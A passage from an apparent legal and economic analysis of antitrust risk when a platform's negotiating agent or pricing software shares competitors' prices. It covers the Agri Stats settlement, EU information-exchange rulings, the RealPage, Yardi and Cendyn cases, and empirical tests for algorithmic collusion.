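Companies in other industries relied on the safety zones too, and an exchange outside them was not automatically unlawful. The chair agent's exchange would have fallen well outside them, because there are only three sellers and the quotes are at most a few days old.

However, the conditions were less protective than they look. The Danish authority published concrete prices about three months late, and the delay did not prevent prices around Aarhus from rising sharply. The Danish figures would have failed the conditions anyway, though, because they identified each plant and the local market had only three owners.

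The Justice Department withdrew the safety zones in February 2023, and the FTC followed in July. The department said that technology, including data algorithms, had changed the competitive value of different kinds of data. In December 2024 the agencies also withdrew their general 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. American Action Forum's *AI Algorithmic Pricing and Information Exchanges* quotes their reasons, which included the guidelines' failure to address AI and algorithmic pricing.

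In February 2026 the agencies asked the public what new guidance should cover, and the FTC listed algorithmic pricing and information sharing among the possible topics. The agencies were still working on the guidance in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Danks and colleagues doubt that it will set precise thresholds, because within days of opening the inquiry the Justice Department told a court that each exchange needs its own analysis. For now, the best evidence of what the department will accept is its settlement with a company that collected data from meat processors.

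### Agri Stats

Agri Stats collected data from the accounting systems of nearly all the large American processors of chicken, pork and turkey. It audited the figures, converted them to common measures and sold them back to the processors in reports hundreds of pages long. Its weekly sales reports came out within days of the week they covered. In the complaint published in the Federal Register as *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), the Justice Department and six states alleged an agreement to exchange information that weakened competition, but did not allege that the processors had agreed on a price.

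A sales report showed a processor how its price for a product, such as a particular pack of chicken breasts, compared with the national average and with the top quarter of prices. It also showed the processor's rank and how much more the processor could earn by charging what the others did. A processor ranked among the cheapest knew it could raise its price, because customers would have few cheaper suppliers to turn to. An executive at the pork company Smithfield summed up the advice as "Just raise your price." Executives at some of the largest processors could not recall ever using the reports to cut a price and win business.

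Agri Stats usually told processors which companies and plants had contributed to a report. Processors could often work out which competitor a figure belonged to, even though the reports did not attach names to individual figures. A processor had to supply its own data to receive anyone else's. Agri Stats refused to sell the reports to supermarkets and restaurants, so a supermarket couldn't tell when it was paying more than average.

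The government's account of the harm fits the chair example closely. In its competitive impact statement, which explains the proposed settlement, the government notes that even without collusion, firms may decide not to cut prices if they expect rivals to see the cuts and respond. It lists four features that make an exchange more dangerous: the information concerns prices, output or costs; it is detailed; it is recent; and competitors trust it. The chair agent's messages can have all four features.

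It also matters whether the disclosed price is lower or higher than the recipient's own. If the agent tells seller A, which has offered $89, that B has offered $85, A has a reason to cut its price. If the agent tells B that the others have offered $89 and $90, B can raise its price to $88 and still win. The second message works like an Agri Stats sales report on a small scale, and a buyer's agent has no good reason to send it.

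Agri Stats stopped its pork and turkey reports in late 2019 after private plaintiffs sued, so the government's economist, Marc Rysman, could compare prices with and without them. After allowing for other influences, he found that pork prices fell by up to 14.7% and turkey prices by up to 13.6% when processors stopped taking part. Bacon prices rose by over 20% when Agri Stats began reporting on bacon, then fell by about 8.6% when it stopped. Chicken processors were nearly twice as likely to raise a price that the reports showed as low as to lower one that they showed as high, whereas the two rates should be about the same in a competitive market.

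These effects are large, and the bacon result is particularly useful because prices moved in both directions. But the direction of the effects is more reliable than the exact percentages. Agri Stats settled before trial, so its experts never tested the figures in front of the judge. The lawsuits that made it stop reporting may also have made processors more cautious about prices, and the pandemic disrupted meat markets a few months later.

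By then Agri Stats had failed to get the case dismissed or decided without a trial. It settled in May 2026 without admitting liability, about a week and a half before the trial was due. The proposed terms are detailed:

- **Prices.** Agri Stats must stop selling its sales reports and advising processors on which prices to raise.
- **Detail.** It may report totals, averages and averages for each quarter of the range, but with few exceptions no figure for a single company or plant. It may not reveal who takes part, how many do, or how they rank.
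- **Age.** Data must be at least 45 days old on average, and production decisions at least 90 days old. February's figures cannot appear before 1 April.
- **Access.** Anyone in the United States can buy most of the remaining reports without supplying data, for no more than the average price that single-plant processors pay.
- **Supervision.** A monitor, paid by Agri Stats, will check compliance for up to seven years. The judgment lasts ten years but can end after seven.

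Its subsidiary, Express Markets, may keep selling national chicken prices because buyers can get them too and they are much less detailed. It can normally add a product category only if at least five processors make the product, none has more than half of the sales, and three meat buyers have asked for it.

In some respects the settlement is looser than the safety zones that the agencies withdrew as out of date.

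| | 1996 safety zones | Agri Stats's remaining reports |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of firms behind a figure | 5 | 3 |
| Largest share of the data from one firm | 25% | 70% |
| Minimum age | More than 3 months | 45 days on average; 90 days for production decisions |

The limits on the number and share of firms apply only to reports that cover at least half of US sales in their segment. If one processor supplies 70% of the data behind a weighted average, a $1 rise in its cost moves the average by 70 cents, so rivals can learn a good deal about it. The settlement makes up for this mainly by keeping prices out of these reports. (The RealPage settlement over rent-pricing software sets a stricter age limit of a year for the nonpublic data it lets the company use in training.)

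In *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case*, the American Economic Liberties Project objected that Agri Stats could go on issuing sales reports and sending consultants to competing processors. The first objection seems inconsistent with the proposed settlement, which bans the existing sales reports, though Express Markets keeps its price reports. A critic quoted in Agri-Pulse's *Proposed settlement would limit Agri Stats reporting* argued more convincingly that processors might get around the ban by making more of their data public. Widening access to sensitive data probably doesn't make sharing it safe, either. A supermarket can use a report to bargain, but builders in Denmark gained little from concrete prices that everyone could read.

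The judge could not approve the settlement until after a 60-day public comment period, which began on 5 June. An order of 18 May has required Agri Stats to follow the terms in the meantime. It also faces private claims, and US law allows successful plaintiffs to recover three times their loss. In August, chicken consumers asked a court to approve a separate settlement under which Agri Stats would remove prices that identify a competitor and stop issuing some forecasts (Martin, *Agri Stats Settlement Targets Poultry Market Reforms*, 2026). In November, a federal judge in Illinois approved about $90 million in settlements over turkey prices (PYMNTS, *Turkey Buyers Secure Final Approval of $90M Price-Fixing Settlements*, 2026).

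### The European approach

An EU authority might not have needed Rysman's calculations, because it can treat some information exchanges as restrictions by object. It must still show that the exchange was harmful enough by its nature, given the market and the kind of information involved.

The EU's Court of Justice also presumes that a firm uses what it learns from a competitor, as long as the firm stays in the market. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), five Dutch mobile phone operators had met once, in June 2001, and discussed cutting the commissions they paid to dealers. The court held that the presumption could apply even after a single meeting. A firm can try to rebut the presumption, but it is difficult to prove that it ignored the information.

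The most important recent ruling concerns Portuguese banks. For more than ten years, fourteen banks told one another the margins they added to the benchmark interest rate on loans to households and businesses, including changes they were planning. They also shared how much each had lent in the previous month. Portugal's competition authority fined the banks a total of €225 million in 2019, without alleging that they had agreed on what to charge.

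In July 2024 the Court of Justice ruled, in *Banco BPN/BIC Português*, that an exchange of information can be a restriction by object even if it isn't part of a wider cartel. The information has to be confidential and strategic, so that it reduces the banks' uncertainty about what their competitors will do. Planned changes to margins met this test, but the court was more doubtful about past lending volumes taken by themselves. The court also relied on the facts that the market was concentrated and hard to enter, and that the exchange was regular and two-way.

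B is not automatically responsible for everything the agent says. The presumption covers what A does with B's price, but the authority must first show that the two sellers coordinated in some way. A Latvian case, *VM Remonts* (2016), sets out when a seller is responsible for an outside contractor's actions. Three companies bid to supply meals to schools, and the same contractor helped prepare all three bids. It used one company's bid as a reference, setting the second 5% below it and the third 5% below the second.

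The Court of Justice held that a company could be liable if it controlled the contractor, if it knew about its competitors' anticompetitive aims and intended to contribute to them, or if it could reasonably have foreseen the conduct and was prepared to accept the risk. The third ground goes further than the English football-shirt and toy cases, where the court doubted that foresight should be enough. It matters for AI agents because a seller that lets a platform's agent bargain for it, after reading that the agent uses every seller's data, will find it hard to say that it could not have foreseen the result.

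### Scoring the chair agent's messages

The ratings below assume that the platform is buying the chairs and that the sellers have made no promises to each other about prices. They are rough judgments, and a single fact about what the sellers knew could change several of them.

| Message from the agent | US risk | EU risk | What matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| To A: "B lists this chair at $100." | Low | Low | Anyone can see the price |
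| To A: "I have an offer at $85." | Low | Low | Whether it is ordinary bargaining, and whether A can be sure the offer is real |
| To A: "B has offered $85." | Low | Medium | Whether B expected the agent to pass on its quote |
| To A: "Most sellers settled near $86 last year." | Low | Low | Whether A can work out B's price from the average |
| To B: "You're the cheapest. The others are at $89 and $90." | Medium | High | Whether the sellers signed up to receive comparisons |
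| To A: "B will stop discounting in January." | Medium | High | Whether B meant A to hear it |

The two systems differ most over B's named quote. In the US, a plaintiff would first have to show an agreement to exchange information. B gave the agent a price to sell chairs, not in return for A's price, so the reciprocity that Douglas relied on is missing. If the platform's terms promise each seller its rivals' quotes in exchange for its own, the case looks much more like that of the box makers. A plaintiff who showed an agreement would still have to prove harm, and the platform could point to every week in which the disclosure made A cut its price.

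In the EU, the terms could be strong evidence that B foresaw the disclosure and accepted the risk. The authority could then presume that A used the quote. It might still struggle to classify the exchange as a restriction by object, because the court considers context, and a buyer using one seller's offer to negotiate with another is often good for competition. If the authority could not show a restriction by object, it would have to prove anticompetitive effects.

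The buyer's usual excuse is much weaker for the message about January. The agent can't buy a chair today at the price B plans to charge next month, so telling A about that price doesn't help the platform bargain. If B intended the agent to pass the plan on and A stayed in the market, an EU authority could probably treat that one exchange as a restriction by object. An American plaintiff with the same message would still need to show that discounts disappeared, unless other evidence supported a price-fixing case.

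## Comparing the facts with the rent and hotel pricing software cases

No court has ruled on a platform negotiating agent. The closest cases concern software that recommends rents to landlords or room rates to hotels, and most rulings in those cases address allegations rather than proven facts. A company that asks a judge to dismiss a lawsuit at the start must argue that the plaintiffs would lose even if everything in their complaint were true. Summary judgment comes later, after the two sides have exchanged evidence, and ends a case in which no important fact is in dispute. A company can therefore lose its motion to dismiss and later win summary judgment, as the software company Yardi did in California.

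### RealPage's recommended rents

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends a rent for each apartment every day. To use it, landlords allegedly had to share information that competitors normally keep private. This included current rents, discounts and apartments about to become available, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Court Sides with Attorney General Rayfield* (2026). Oregon and the other states that sued alleged that RealPage pooled this information, used it to recommend rents and pushed property managers to accept the recommendations automatically. The federal government also objected to features that limited how far a recommended rent could fall.

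Suppose a landlord has ten apartments coming vacant next month. Without pricing software, it might cut the rent to fill them. If the software has data showing that nearby buildings are almost full, it can recommend keeping the rent the same, because renters will have few other places to go. A limit on rent decreases makes a cut even less likely, and with automatic acceptance, nobody in the landlord's office has to review the decision.

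No trial has tested these allegations. Renters began suing in late 2022, and their class actions named RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). In December 2023 Waverly Crenshaw, the chief federal judge in Nashville, refused to dismiss the main case. He thought the renters had clearly alleged that RealPage put a "melting pot of confidential competitor information" through its algorithm (quoted in Kully and Racowski's *Latest Collusion-by-Algorithm Ruling Offers More of Same*, 2024). To Crenshaw, the most persuasive sign of an agreement was that each landlord allegedly supplied its data knowing that its competitors had to do the same.

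But Crenshaw chose the rule of reason, so the renters would have had to prove that the arrangement harmed competition. They had not said when each landlord joined, and they had not alleged that the landlords expressly agreed with one another or handed over all control of rents. He also thought that price fixing by algorithm was too new for economists to have shown that it always does harm.

The renters never had to meet that burden. In October 2026 the Nashville court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million. Spread evenly over 50 landlords, that would be about $7 million each. With triple damages at stake, even a landlord that expected to win had a reason to pay, so the settlements don't prove how the software affected rents.

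The Justice Department and several states, including Oregon, sued RealPage in 2024. The department's case ended in a consent judgment that restricts RealPage's use of competitors' nonpublic data. The summary of MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (18 May 2026) describes the approval as preliminary, but the headline is probably right. Preliminary approval is normally a step in class actions, and by September RealPage was arguing that the settlement left the states with nothing to sue over.

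The states said the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage did not affect their claims, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*, and on 2 October a judge refused to dismiss their case. Some states may have joined the federal settlement, since MLex lists "plaintiff states" as parties to it, but Oregon and others are still suing. Oregon and a group of other states also sued several large landlords in January 2025. The District of Columbia has its own case against RealPage and landlords. A jury trial was set for 29 March 2027, but the judge has cancelled that date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

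### Yardi in two courts

Yardi, a competitor of RealPage, sells rent-setting software called Revenue IQ, formerly RENTmaximizer. Renters sued Yardi and its clients in a federal court in Seattle and in a California state court, and the two courts have so far ruled differently.

In the Seattle case, *Duffy v. Yardi*, renters sued Yardi and ten apartment owners or operators. They allege that Yardi advertised its software as a way to charge more than a competitive market would allow. Landlords who already used it said publicly that they no longer had to offer special deals or worry about being underbid. Judge Robert Lasnik compared this to the letter in *Interstate Circuit*, in which a cinema chain invited eight film distributors to join the same scheme. The renters say each new client accepted an invitation to trade its confidential data for higher rents, knowing the others had accepted too.

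In the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Defendants' Joint Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Lasnik let the case go ahead under the per se rule. He openly disagreed with Crenshaw, who had accepted that the RealPage renters plausibly alleged a price-fixing agreement but declined to apply that rule, partly because of gaps in their account of the agreement. Lasnik treated whether there was an agreement and which rule applies as separate questions, because weak evidence may mean that there was no agreement but doesn't make price fixing any less harmful if there was one. It also didn't matter to him that the alleged price-fixers had used new technology.

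Lasnik's reasoning is tighter, but the result depends on what the landlords agreed to do. The Seattle renters allege that the landlords agreed to supply their data, use the software and charge what it recommended. If the evidence shows only that they agreed to share data, the case is about information exchange, and the rule of reason should apply after all. Lasnik also explained that the defendants might still win by showing that Yardi had advertised its product differently, that the landlords had provided no confidential information, or that they had often ignored the recommendations.

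Yardi took the second of those routes in California. Judge Michael Markman had let *Mach v. Yardi* past the first stage for reasons similar to Lasnik's. The two sides then agreed to start with whether Yardi used one client's data to calculate another's recommendations, and Yardi handed over its source code.

Markman's order of 6 October 2025, which accompanies the Superior Court of California, County of Alameda's *Proposed Final Judgment*, describes the experts' findings about Revenue IQ. Landlords enter their own rents into the program, but it cannot use them to recommend rents to anyone else. It gets rival rents from other sources. Yardi's agents telephone landlords, pretend to be looking for an apartment and record the prices they hear. A landlord can then choose three to five comparable properties for each type of apartment. An optional feature forecasts how many apartments will be free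 in 30 days by applying nationwide weights to the landlord's own data.

Of the software's features, that one came closest to carrying information between clients, because the nationwide trends behind the weights include prices. But a national trend reveals almost nothing about one building. Markman accepted that the rents collected by telephone could be commercially sensitive even though any caller could get them. He focused on Yardi's use of subterfuge to get them, which seemed "the exact opposite" of landlords agreeing to give data in exchange for data.

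The renters then argued instead that the landlords had accepted Yardi's invitation to adopt the same algorithm, so it made no difference what data went into it. Markman rejected this because there was no evidence of an agreement among the landlords, and using the same software as a competitor is not an antitrust violation. He added that this theory would probably fall under the rule of reason, and that the renters would struggle to show market power over all rental housing in California. According to Inside Class Actions, this was the first algorithmic price-fixing case to reach a summary judgment decision.

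In Seattle, Yardi tried to repeat its earlier success. It told the federal court in November 2025 that the source code confirmed its software did not rely on competitors' confidential data, according to the case history in Law360's *Duffy v. Yardi Systems Inc et al*. In October 2026 the court largely denied Yardi summary judgment and let the renters seek evidence from the landlords, Law360 reported in *Landlord Discovery Greenlit In Yardi Rental Rate Software Suit*.

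The three Yardi rulings conflict less than they appear to. In 2024 Lasnik had to assume that the software pooled confidential data, while Markman had evidence that it did not. The 2026 Seattle ruling allows more fact-finding before the court decides, so it doesn't establish that Markman was wrong. Markman was applying California's antitrust law, and his decision does not bind a federal court.

*Renters Fight Yardi's Quick Win Bid In Antitrust Case* (Monterose, 2026) reported that the renters in Seattle also wanted to know how Yardi's employees had allegedly pushed landlords to raise rents. Source code can show which data the software uses, but not what salespeople promised or what the landlords understood about one another. But if the software really pools no data, the renters lose their best reason for thinking that the landlords had a deal. They would then need something like the testimony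 in the toy case, where a retailer's executive admitted carrying assurances between manufacturers.

The chair platform could not use Yardi's defence. Its agent has to compare the sellers' quotes, so the platform's code would show that the agent can read every one of them.

### One hotel program, two results

Cendyn sells pricing software to hotels. Guests in Las Vegas and Atlantic City sued over the software, and trial judges had dismissed both cases by September 2024. Only the Atlantic City plaintiffs won on appeal.

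In the Las Vegas case, *Gibson v. Cendyn*, the guests dropped their hub-and-spoke claim before the appeal. They argued instead that the hotels' separate licences for the software together restrained trade. They did not allege that the software shared one hotel's confidential information with another. The Ninth Circuit ruled against them in August 2025. Judge Bea, who wrote both this opinion and the earlier guitar decision, reasoned that a licence to receive advice does not stop a hotel from setting its own prices, and that a hotel may follow the advice most of the time simply because it trusts it.

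Bea left open two ways for a similar case to succeed. If competing hotels agreed among themselves to follow the recommendations, that would be a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. He also wrote that his analysis might change if the guests had alleged that Cendyn shared each hotel's confidential information with the others. On 20 April 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

The Atlantic City guests alleged both. They say Cendyn's Rainmaker software connects directly to each casino-hotel's systems and continuously collects its current room prices and occupancy. It combines these with the same data from competitors, calculates an "optimal" rate several times a day and uploads that rate to the hotel's booking system. A hotel can override the rate, but Cendyn allegedly says that overrides are for "need and extreme circumstances" and scores hotels on how often they override the rates. The guests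 also allege, attributing the figure to Cendyn, that hotels accept about 90% of the recommended rates.

The trial judge thought the alleged conspiracy lacked a rim, meaning an agreement among the hotels themselves. The hotels had started using Rainmaker at different times over 14 years and kept the final say over prices, and the judge read the complaint as not alleging that Cendyn pooled the hotels' data. Judge Theodore McKee disagreed on each point in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026) and reinstated the case on 29 July. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) notes that this was the first time a federal appeals court had let a claim of algorithmic price fixing survive a motion to dismiss.

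McKee looked at what the hotels did from 2018 on, when all of them were using the software, rather than at when each had signed up. Pricing software changes as it receives more data, so a scheme could begin long after the first hotel joined. In the guitar case, by contrast, the fact that the manufacturers had adopted their pricing policies over several years counted against the plaintiffs. Under McKee's approach, chair sellers would get little protection from having joined the platform in different years.

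He also relied on an incentive peculiar to casinos. Suppose a hotel can sell 80 rooms at $125 or 100 rooms at $95. The higher rate brings in $10,000 and the lower one $9,500, so an ordinary hotel would leave 20 rooms empty. But if the guests in each room also lose $60 in the casino, the higher rate brings in $14,800 and the lower one $15,500. Atlantic City's casino-hotels had long kept room rates low for this reason. According to the guests, the casino-hotels then raised rates even as occupancy fell. In 2022 they rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them.

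McKee wrote that he could "think of no other explanation" than collusion for hotels behaving this way, which seems too strong. On those figures, room revenue rose by about 19%. Rooms brought in about 19% of the industry's revenue in 2019, so the increase was worth about 3.6% of the total. If hotel guests accounted for half of all other revenue, losing 5% of them would have cost about 2% of the total. Raising rates may therefore have paid off for the hotels as a group, as we would expect under either a cartel or tacit collusion. These totals don't show whether a single hotel could have gained by cutting its rate alone, which is what matters for telling independent conduct from an agreement. Hard Rock, which opened in 2018, also didn't fit the pattern, since its prices showed no clear trend and its occupancy mostly rose.

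The court also credited other evidence. Morgan Lewis' *Cornish-Adebiyi* (2026) lists it, including presentations in which Cendyn encouraged the hotels to avoid "price wars" by using Rainmaker. The guests also allege that each hotel knew its recommended rates drew on every user's confidential data, and knew that the other hotels knew this too. This closely resembles Glad's example of competitors that knowingly feed the same model and follow its prices.

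McKee treated a recommended rate as a way of passing on information. The hotels never see one another's occupancy figures, but he reasoned that each benefits from them through the rate. A hotel doesn't need its rival's figures if the software has already used them to calculate that a discount is unnecessary, so Harrington's point that clients can't work backwards from a recommended price doesn't refute McKee's reasoning.

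Lawyers disagree about whether the two appeals courts are in conflict. Alston & Bird (2026) call it a split in nearly identical cases, while Arnold & Porter think the decisions are largely compatible. Arnold & Porter have the better argument, since the Las Vegas guests had dropped the hub-and-spoke claim and did not allege any sharing of confidential data. The opinions still differ on what a high acceptance rate shows. Bea saw it as consistent with trust in the software, whereas McKee saw it as support for an agreement, at least where the vendor makes it awkward to refuse. Trial courts are also reaching different results. In March 2026 a federal judge in Illinois dismissed a similar case against the travel technology company Amadeus.

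The guests in the two cities also described the same product differently, and McKee said he had drawn no conclusions about how it works. The Atlantic City case now moves on to evidence. If Cendyn's code keeps each hotel's data separate, as Yardi's did, the company could still win at summary judgment.

### Where the chair agent fits

| Software | What it pooled | What users got back | Did they have to follow it? | Result so far |
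|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealPage (alleged) | Landlords' rents, discounts and coming vacancies | A recommended rent | No, but RealPage pushed automatic acceptance | Renters' case went ahead under the rule of reason, then settled; federal case settled; state and DC cases continue |
| Yardi, Seattle (alleged) | Landlords' confidential prices and vacancies | A recommended rent | No, but they mostly did | Case went ahead under the per se rule; court largely denied summary judgment |
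| Yardi, California (on the evidence) | No client's confidential prices; rents collected by telephone, national trends | A recommended rent | No | Yardi won summary judgment |
| Cendyn, Las Vegas (alleged) | No sharing of confidential data alleged | A recommended room rate | No | Ninth Circuit upheld dismissal |
| Cendyn, Atlantic City (alleged) | Hotels' current prices and occupancy | A room rate, uploaded automatically | They could override it, but accepted about 90% | Third Circuit reinstated the case |
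| Chair agent | Sellers' confidential quotes to the platform | Rivals' quotes, in messages or through counteroffers | There is nothing to follow | No case yet |

The chair agent pools confidential prices, as the Atlantic City software allegedly does, but it doesn't recommend that anybody charge a particular price. The plaintiffs who got past a motion to dismiss alleged both that the software pooled confidential data and that its users mostly charged what it recommended. A plaintiff suing over the chair agent would have strong evidence of pooling but no evidence that sellers followed recommended prices.

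The agent also bargains for a buyer, whereas RealPage, Yardi and Cendyn work for landlords and hotels and sell their software partly by promising higher revenue. A platform that buys the chairs itself has no reason to promise sellers an end to price wars. It can also say that it tells A about B's quote to get a better price from A, which would be one of the legitimate business reasons that McKee said rarely exist for giving competitors the benefit of one another's confidential data. This justification is less convincing if the platform takes a percentage of each sale, and it does not cover telling B that its rivals' prices are higher.

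The chair agent is also worse than the pricing software because it reveals quotes in conversation. A landlord who receives a recommended rent of $2,000 learns what to charge for one apartment today, but not what the building across the street charges. When the agent tells A that B has offered $85, A learns something about B that it can use with all its other customers. The message would show what A had learned, so a plaintiff would not need McKee's reasoning about what a recommendation conveys, or an expert to read the source code. If the agent reveals B's price only through its counteroffers, the plaintiff would need a replay test to show the connection.

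Because the agent doesn't recommend prices, there is also no acceptance rate. The 90% figure mattered a great deal in Atlantic City, and a court would want some equivalent for the chair sellers. A reviewer could measure how often a seller raises its next quote to within a dollar of the price the agent mentioned, leaving out cuts made to beat a rival. If B does this in nine weeks out of ten, it is behaving much like a hotel that accepts a recommended rate. Even then, B may only be responding to what it has learned, without any commitment to A or C.

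The chair agent also has a narrower reach than Rainmaker, which McKee described as allegedly coordinating prices for most of the Atlantic City market. The agent receives only the offers that A, B and C make to one platform, and they can charge other customers whatever they like. How much this helps the platform depends on its share of their sales. If it buys most of their chairs, the difference from Atlantic City is small.

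The comparison would change if the platform gave A, B and C their own agent, which read all their quotes and stock levels, recommended a price each week and submitted it automatically unless the seller objected. Suppose the platform also told them that the agent would help them avoid undercutting one another. If each seller independently accepted 90% of the recommendations, all three would charge the recommended price in about 73% of weeks. These facts would be very close to the ones McKee thought sufficient, and each seller's right to refuse would probably not get the case dismissed. A platform that already negotiates with sellers could add such a tool fairly easily.

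## Measuring what happens to prices as more sellers use one platform's agent

Few of the rulings on rent and hotel software used evidence of what had happened to prices. Price records can provide some of that evidence. If an agent weakens competition by passing prices between sellers, its effect on prices should grow as more sellers use it.

Suppose 100 sellers offer chairs in a city and ten of them use the platform's agent. When one of the ten gives a secret discount, the agent can tell the other nine but not the 90 sellers who don't use it. There are 9,900 ways to pair a seller that cuts its price with a rival that might find out, and the agent connects only 90 of those pairs, less than 1%. With 50 sellers it connects about 25%, and with 90 sellers about 81%. Doubling the adoption rate roughly quadruples the number of pairs the agent connects, so early growth in adoption may look harmless.

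### Harrington's test

*An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement* (Harrington, 2024) uses the adoption rate to test whether firms that buy the same pricing software agreed to adopt it. Their average price should rise with the adoption rate if they agreed, and should not change with it if each firm decided independently.

The second prediction is surprising because it suggests that a software company may not help its customers charge more. To see why, suppose many sellers make slightly different chairs at a cost of $60 each. A seller's weekly sales are 140, minus three times its own price, plus twice its rivals' average price. If everyone charges $80, each seller sells 60 chairs and earns $1,200. No seller can earn more by changing only its own price, so $80 is the competitive price. The monopoly price is $100, at which each seller sells 40 chairs and earns $1,600.

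Now suppose nearly all of a seller's rivals use software that sets their price at $90. If the seller uses it too, it sells 50 chairs and earns $1,500. If it doesn't, it can charge about $83, sell 70 chairs and earn about $1,630. The higher price makes the software less attractive, because a seller will pay only for the profit the software adds. A vendor whose customers decide independently therefore keeps the average price at $80 and earns its fee by adjusting prices to changes in demand faster than the sellers could.

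An agreement changes the comparison. If the sellers join only as a group, the alternative is that nobody joins and each earns $1,200. The vendor can then charge the most for software that maximises the group's profit. With these figures, the users' average price becomes

60 + 120 / (6 − 2θ − θ²)

where θ is the adoption rate.

| Adoption rate | Users' average price, no agreement | Users' average price, agreement | Non-users' average price, agreement |
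|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $80.00 | $80.73 | $80.03 |
| 50% | $80.00 | $85.26 | $81.05 |
| 90% | $80.00 | $95.40 | $84.78 |
| 100% | $80.00 | $100.00 | None left |

When 10% of sellers use the agent, even an outright cartel among them raises prices by less than a dollar a chair, because a bigger increase would send too many customers to the other sellers. Most of the price rise comes after half the sellers have joined. A reviewer who compared cities with adoption rates of 5% and 15% would probably find no price difference, whether or not there was an agreement.

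Harrington also considered comparing users' prices with non-users', but that could fail if sellers with low costs are more likely to adopt the software. He needs data on who adopted it, what they charged and anything else that affects prices, from several markets or a long enough period for the adoption rate to vary. (A defendant in litigation over hotel software retained him after he had started the study.)

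The test can miss collusion. With only two sellers, an agreement between them leaves no partial adoption to compare. If sellers that don't use the agent are also in the cartel, prices may be at the monopoly level whatever the adoption rate.

### Demand, costs and the audit

Demand is the most obvious confounder. If sellers adopt the software while the market is growing, prices may rise for that reason alone. In Harrington's model, the software also responds more strongly to demand when more sellers use it, even without an agreement. In the chair example, suppose the 140 in the sales formula falls to 120 when demand is weak and rises to 160 when it is strong.

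| | Users' price at 25% adoption | Users' price at 75% adoption |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement, weak demand | $76.00 | $73.33 |
| No agreement, strong demand | $84.00 | $86.67 |
| Agreement, weak demand | $78.07 | $83.81 |
| Agreement, strong demand | $86.07 | $97.14 |

An analyst with data only from years of strong demand would see prices rise with adoption and might wrongly infer a cartel, so the records need to cover periods of weak demand too.

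The order in which sellers adopt the agent can also distort the results. If sellers with high costs join first, they raise the average price among adopters while adoption is still low, which can hide the effect of an agreement. The average can also rise without an agreement if those sellers join last. Harrington would prefer to use differences in adoption that are unrelated to costs or demand, such as those that arise when a vendor has too few staff to install its software everywhere at once.

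A reviewer with access to the software can avoid much of this by testing it directly. In the audit version of the price test that Harrington describes, the reviewer runs the software under the same demand conditions at different adoption rates. If a higher adoption rate raises the price under a large share of those conditions, the vendor probably designed the software for an agreement. The two cases differ in the table's rows for weak demand, where adding users lowers the price if there is no agreement and raises it if there is one. An audit has to wait until a court orders the vendor to hand over its software, but plaintiffs can sometimes run the price test on public data before they sue.

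Neither version proves an agreement. Harrington accepts in *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law* that a vendor may sometimes have an incentive to recommend high prices without its customers' support or even their knowledge. The inference to an agreement is even weaker for the chair agent, because exposing more discounts could sustain tacit collusion without one. If chair prices rose with the adoption rate, that would be better evidence of harm than of an agreement among the sellers.

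### Apartment rents

*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) uses yearly rents and occupancy rates for apartment buildings in 50 American metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. The data covered 37,216 buildings by the end. Calder-Wang and Kim used archived surveys, press releases and social media to work out which management companies had adopted pricing software, and when. In 2019 those companies ran about a quarter of the buildings and a third of the apartments. Nearly all used RealPage's YieldStar or Lease Rent Options (LRO), which RealPage bought in December 2017.

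Calder-Wang and Kim first compared users with non-users in the same metropolitan area and rent bracket. Users charged almost 4% less in 2009, during the recession. In 2015, during the recovery, they charged 2.7% more and had slightly emptier buildings. A landlord whose software detects falling demand early has a reason to undercut competitors in a recession, while a cartel has no obvious reason to. The results are therefore good evidence that the software makes rents more responsive to demand. The evidence that the lower rents filled apartments is weaker, because the estimated occupancy gain in 2009 was only 0.4 percentage points and could have been zero.

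They then compared users' rents across neighbourhoods with different adoption rates, which is close to Harrington's test. Going from no local use of a product to universal use was associated with rents about 4% higher for YieldStar's users and 7% higher for LRO's. Occupancy was 4.0 and 5.6 percentage points lower, respectively. Growing demand is an unlikely explanation because it should have raised occupancy as well as rents. Rents for one product's users also did not change significantly when their neighbours adopted the other product.

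Calder-Wang and Kim acknowledge that higher local costs could still raise both rents and the number of empty apartments. Their results were also weaker when they used larger postal areas instead of neighbourhoods, and the rise in rents for YieldStar's users was no longer statistically significant.

To account for costs, they estimated how renters in ten cities choose between buildings. They then tested whether rents fitted better with each landlord maximising its own profit or with users of the same software maximising their joint profit. For 2009 to 2017, joint profit fitted better for both YieldStar and LRO. They found no significant evidence of coordination between the two products' users. They also found no significant evidence of full coordination among all users after RealPage owned both products, perhaps because RealPage kept running them separately.

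Calder-Wang and Kim use "coordination" to mean only that prices fit this pattern. They had no access to the software and did not look for an agreement. They point out that software could produce the same pattern by mistake. For example, if it did not account for competitors' reactions, or if several landlords tested higher rents at the same time, it could underestimate how many tenants a landlord would lose by raising its rent alone.

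### How much coordination cost renters

The estimated cost is modest. Calder-Wang and Kim put it at about $25 a month per apartment in 2019, or 1.4% of an average rent of about $1,800. For the 4.2 million apartments that used the software, this comes to $105 million a month, or about $1.26 billion a year. (They give $1.5 billion a year, which doesn't match their monthly figure.)

A rough calculation shows why the figure is small. When a building raises its rent, only about 21% of the tenants who leave move to another building in the database. Each product had about a sixth of the apartments in the database, so only 3% or 4% of departing tenants would end up with a landlord who used the same software. Landlords who coordinate get back only those tenants, so coordination gives them little extra reason to raise rents.

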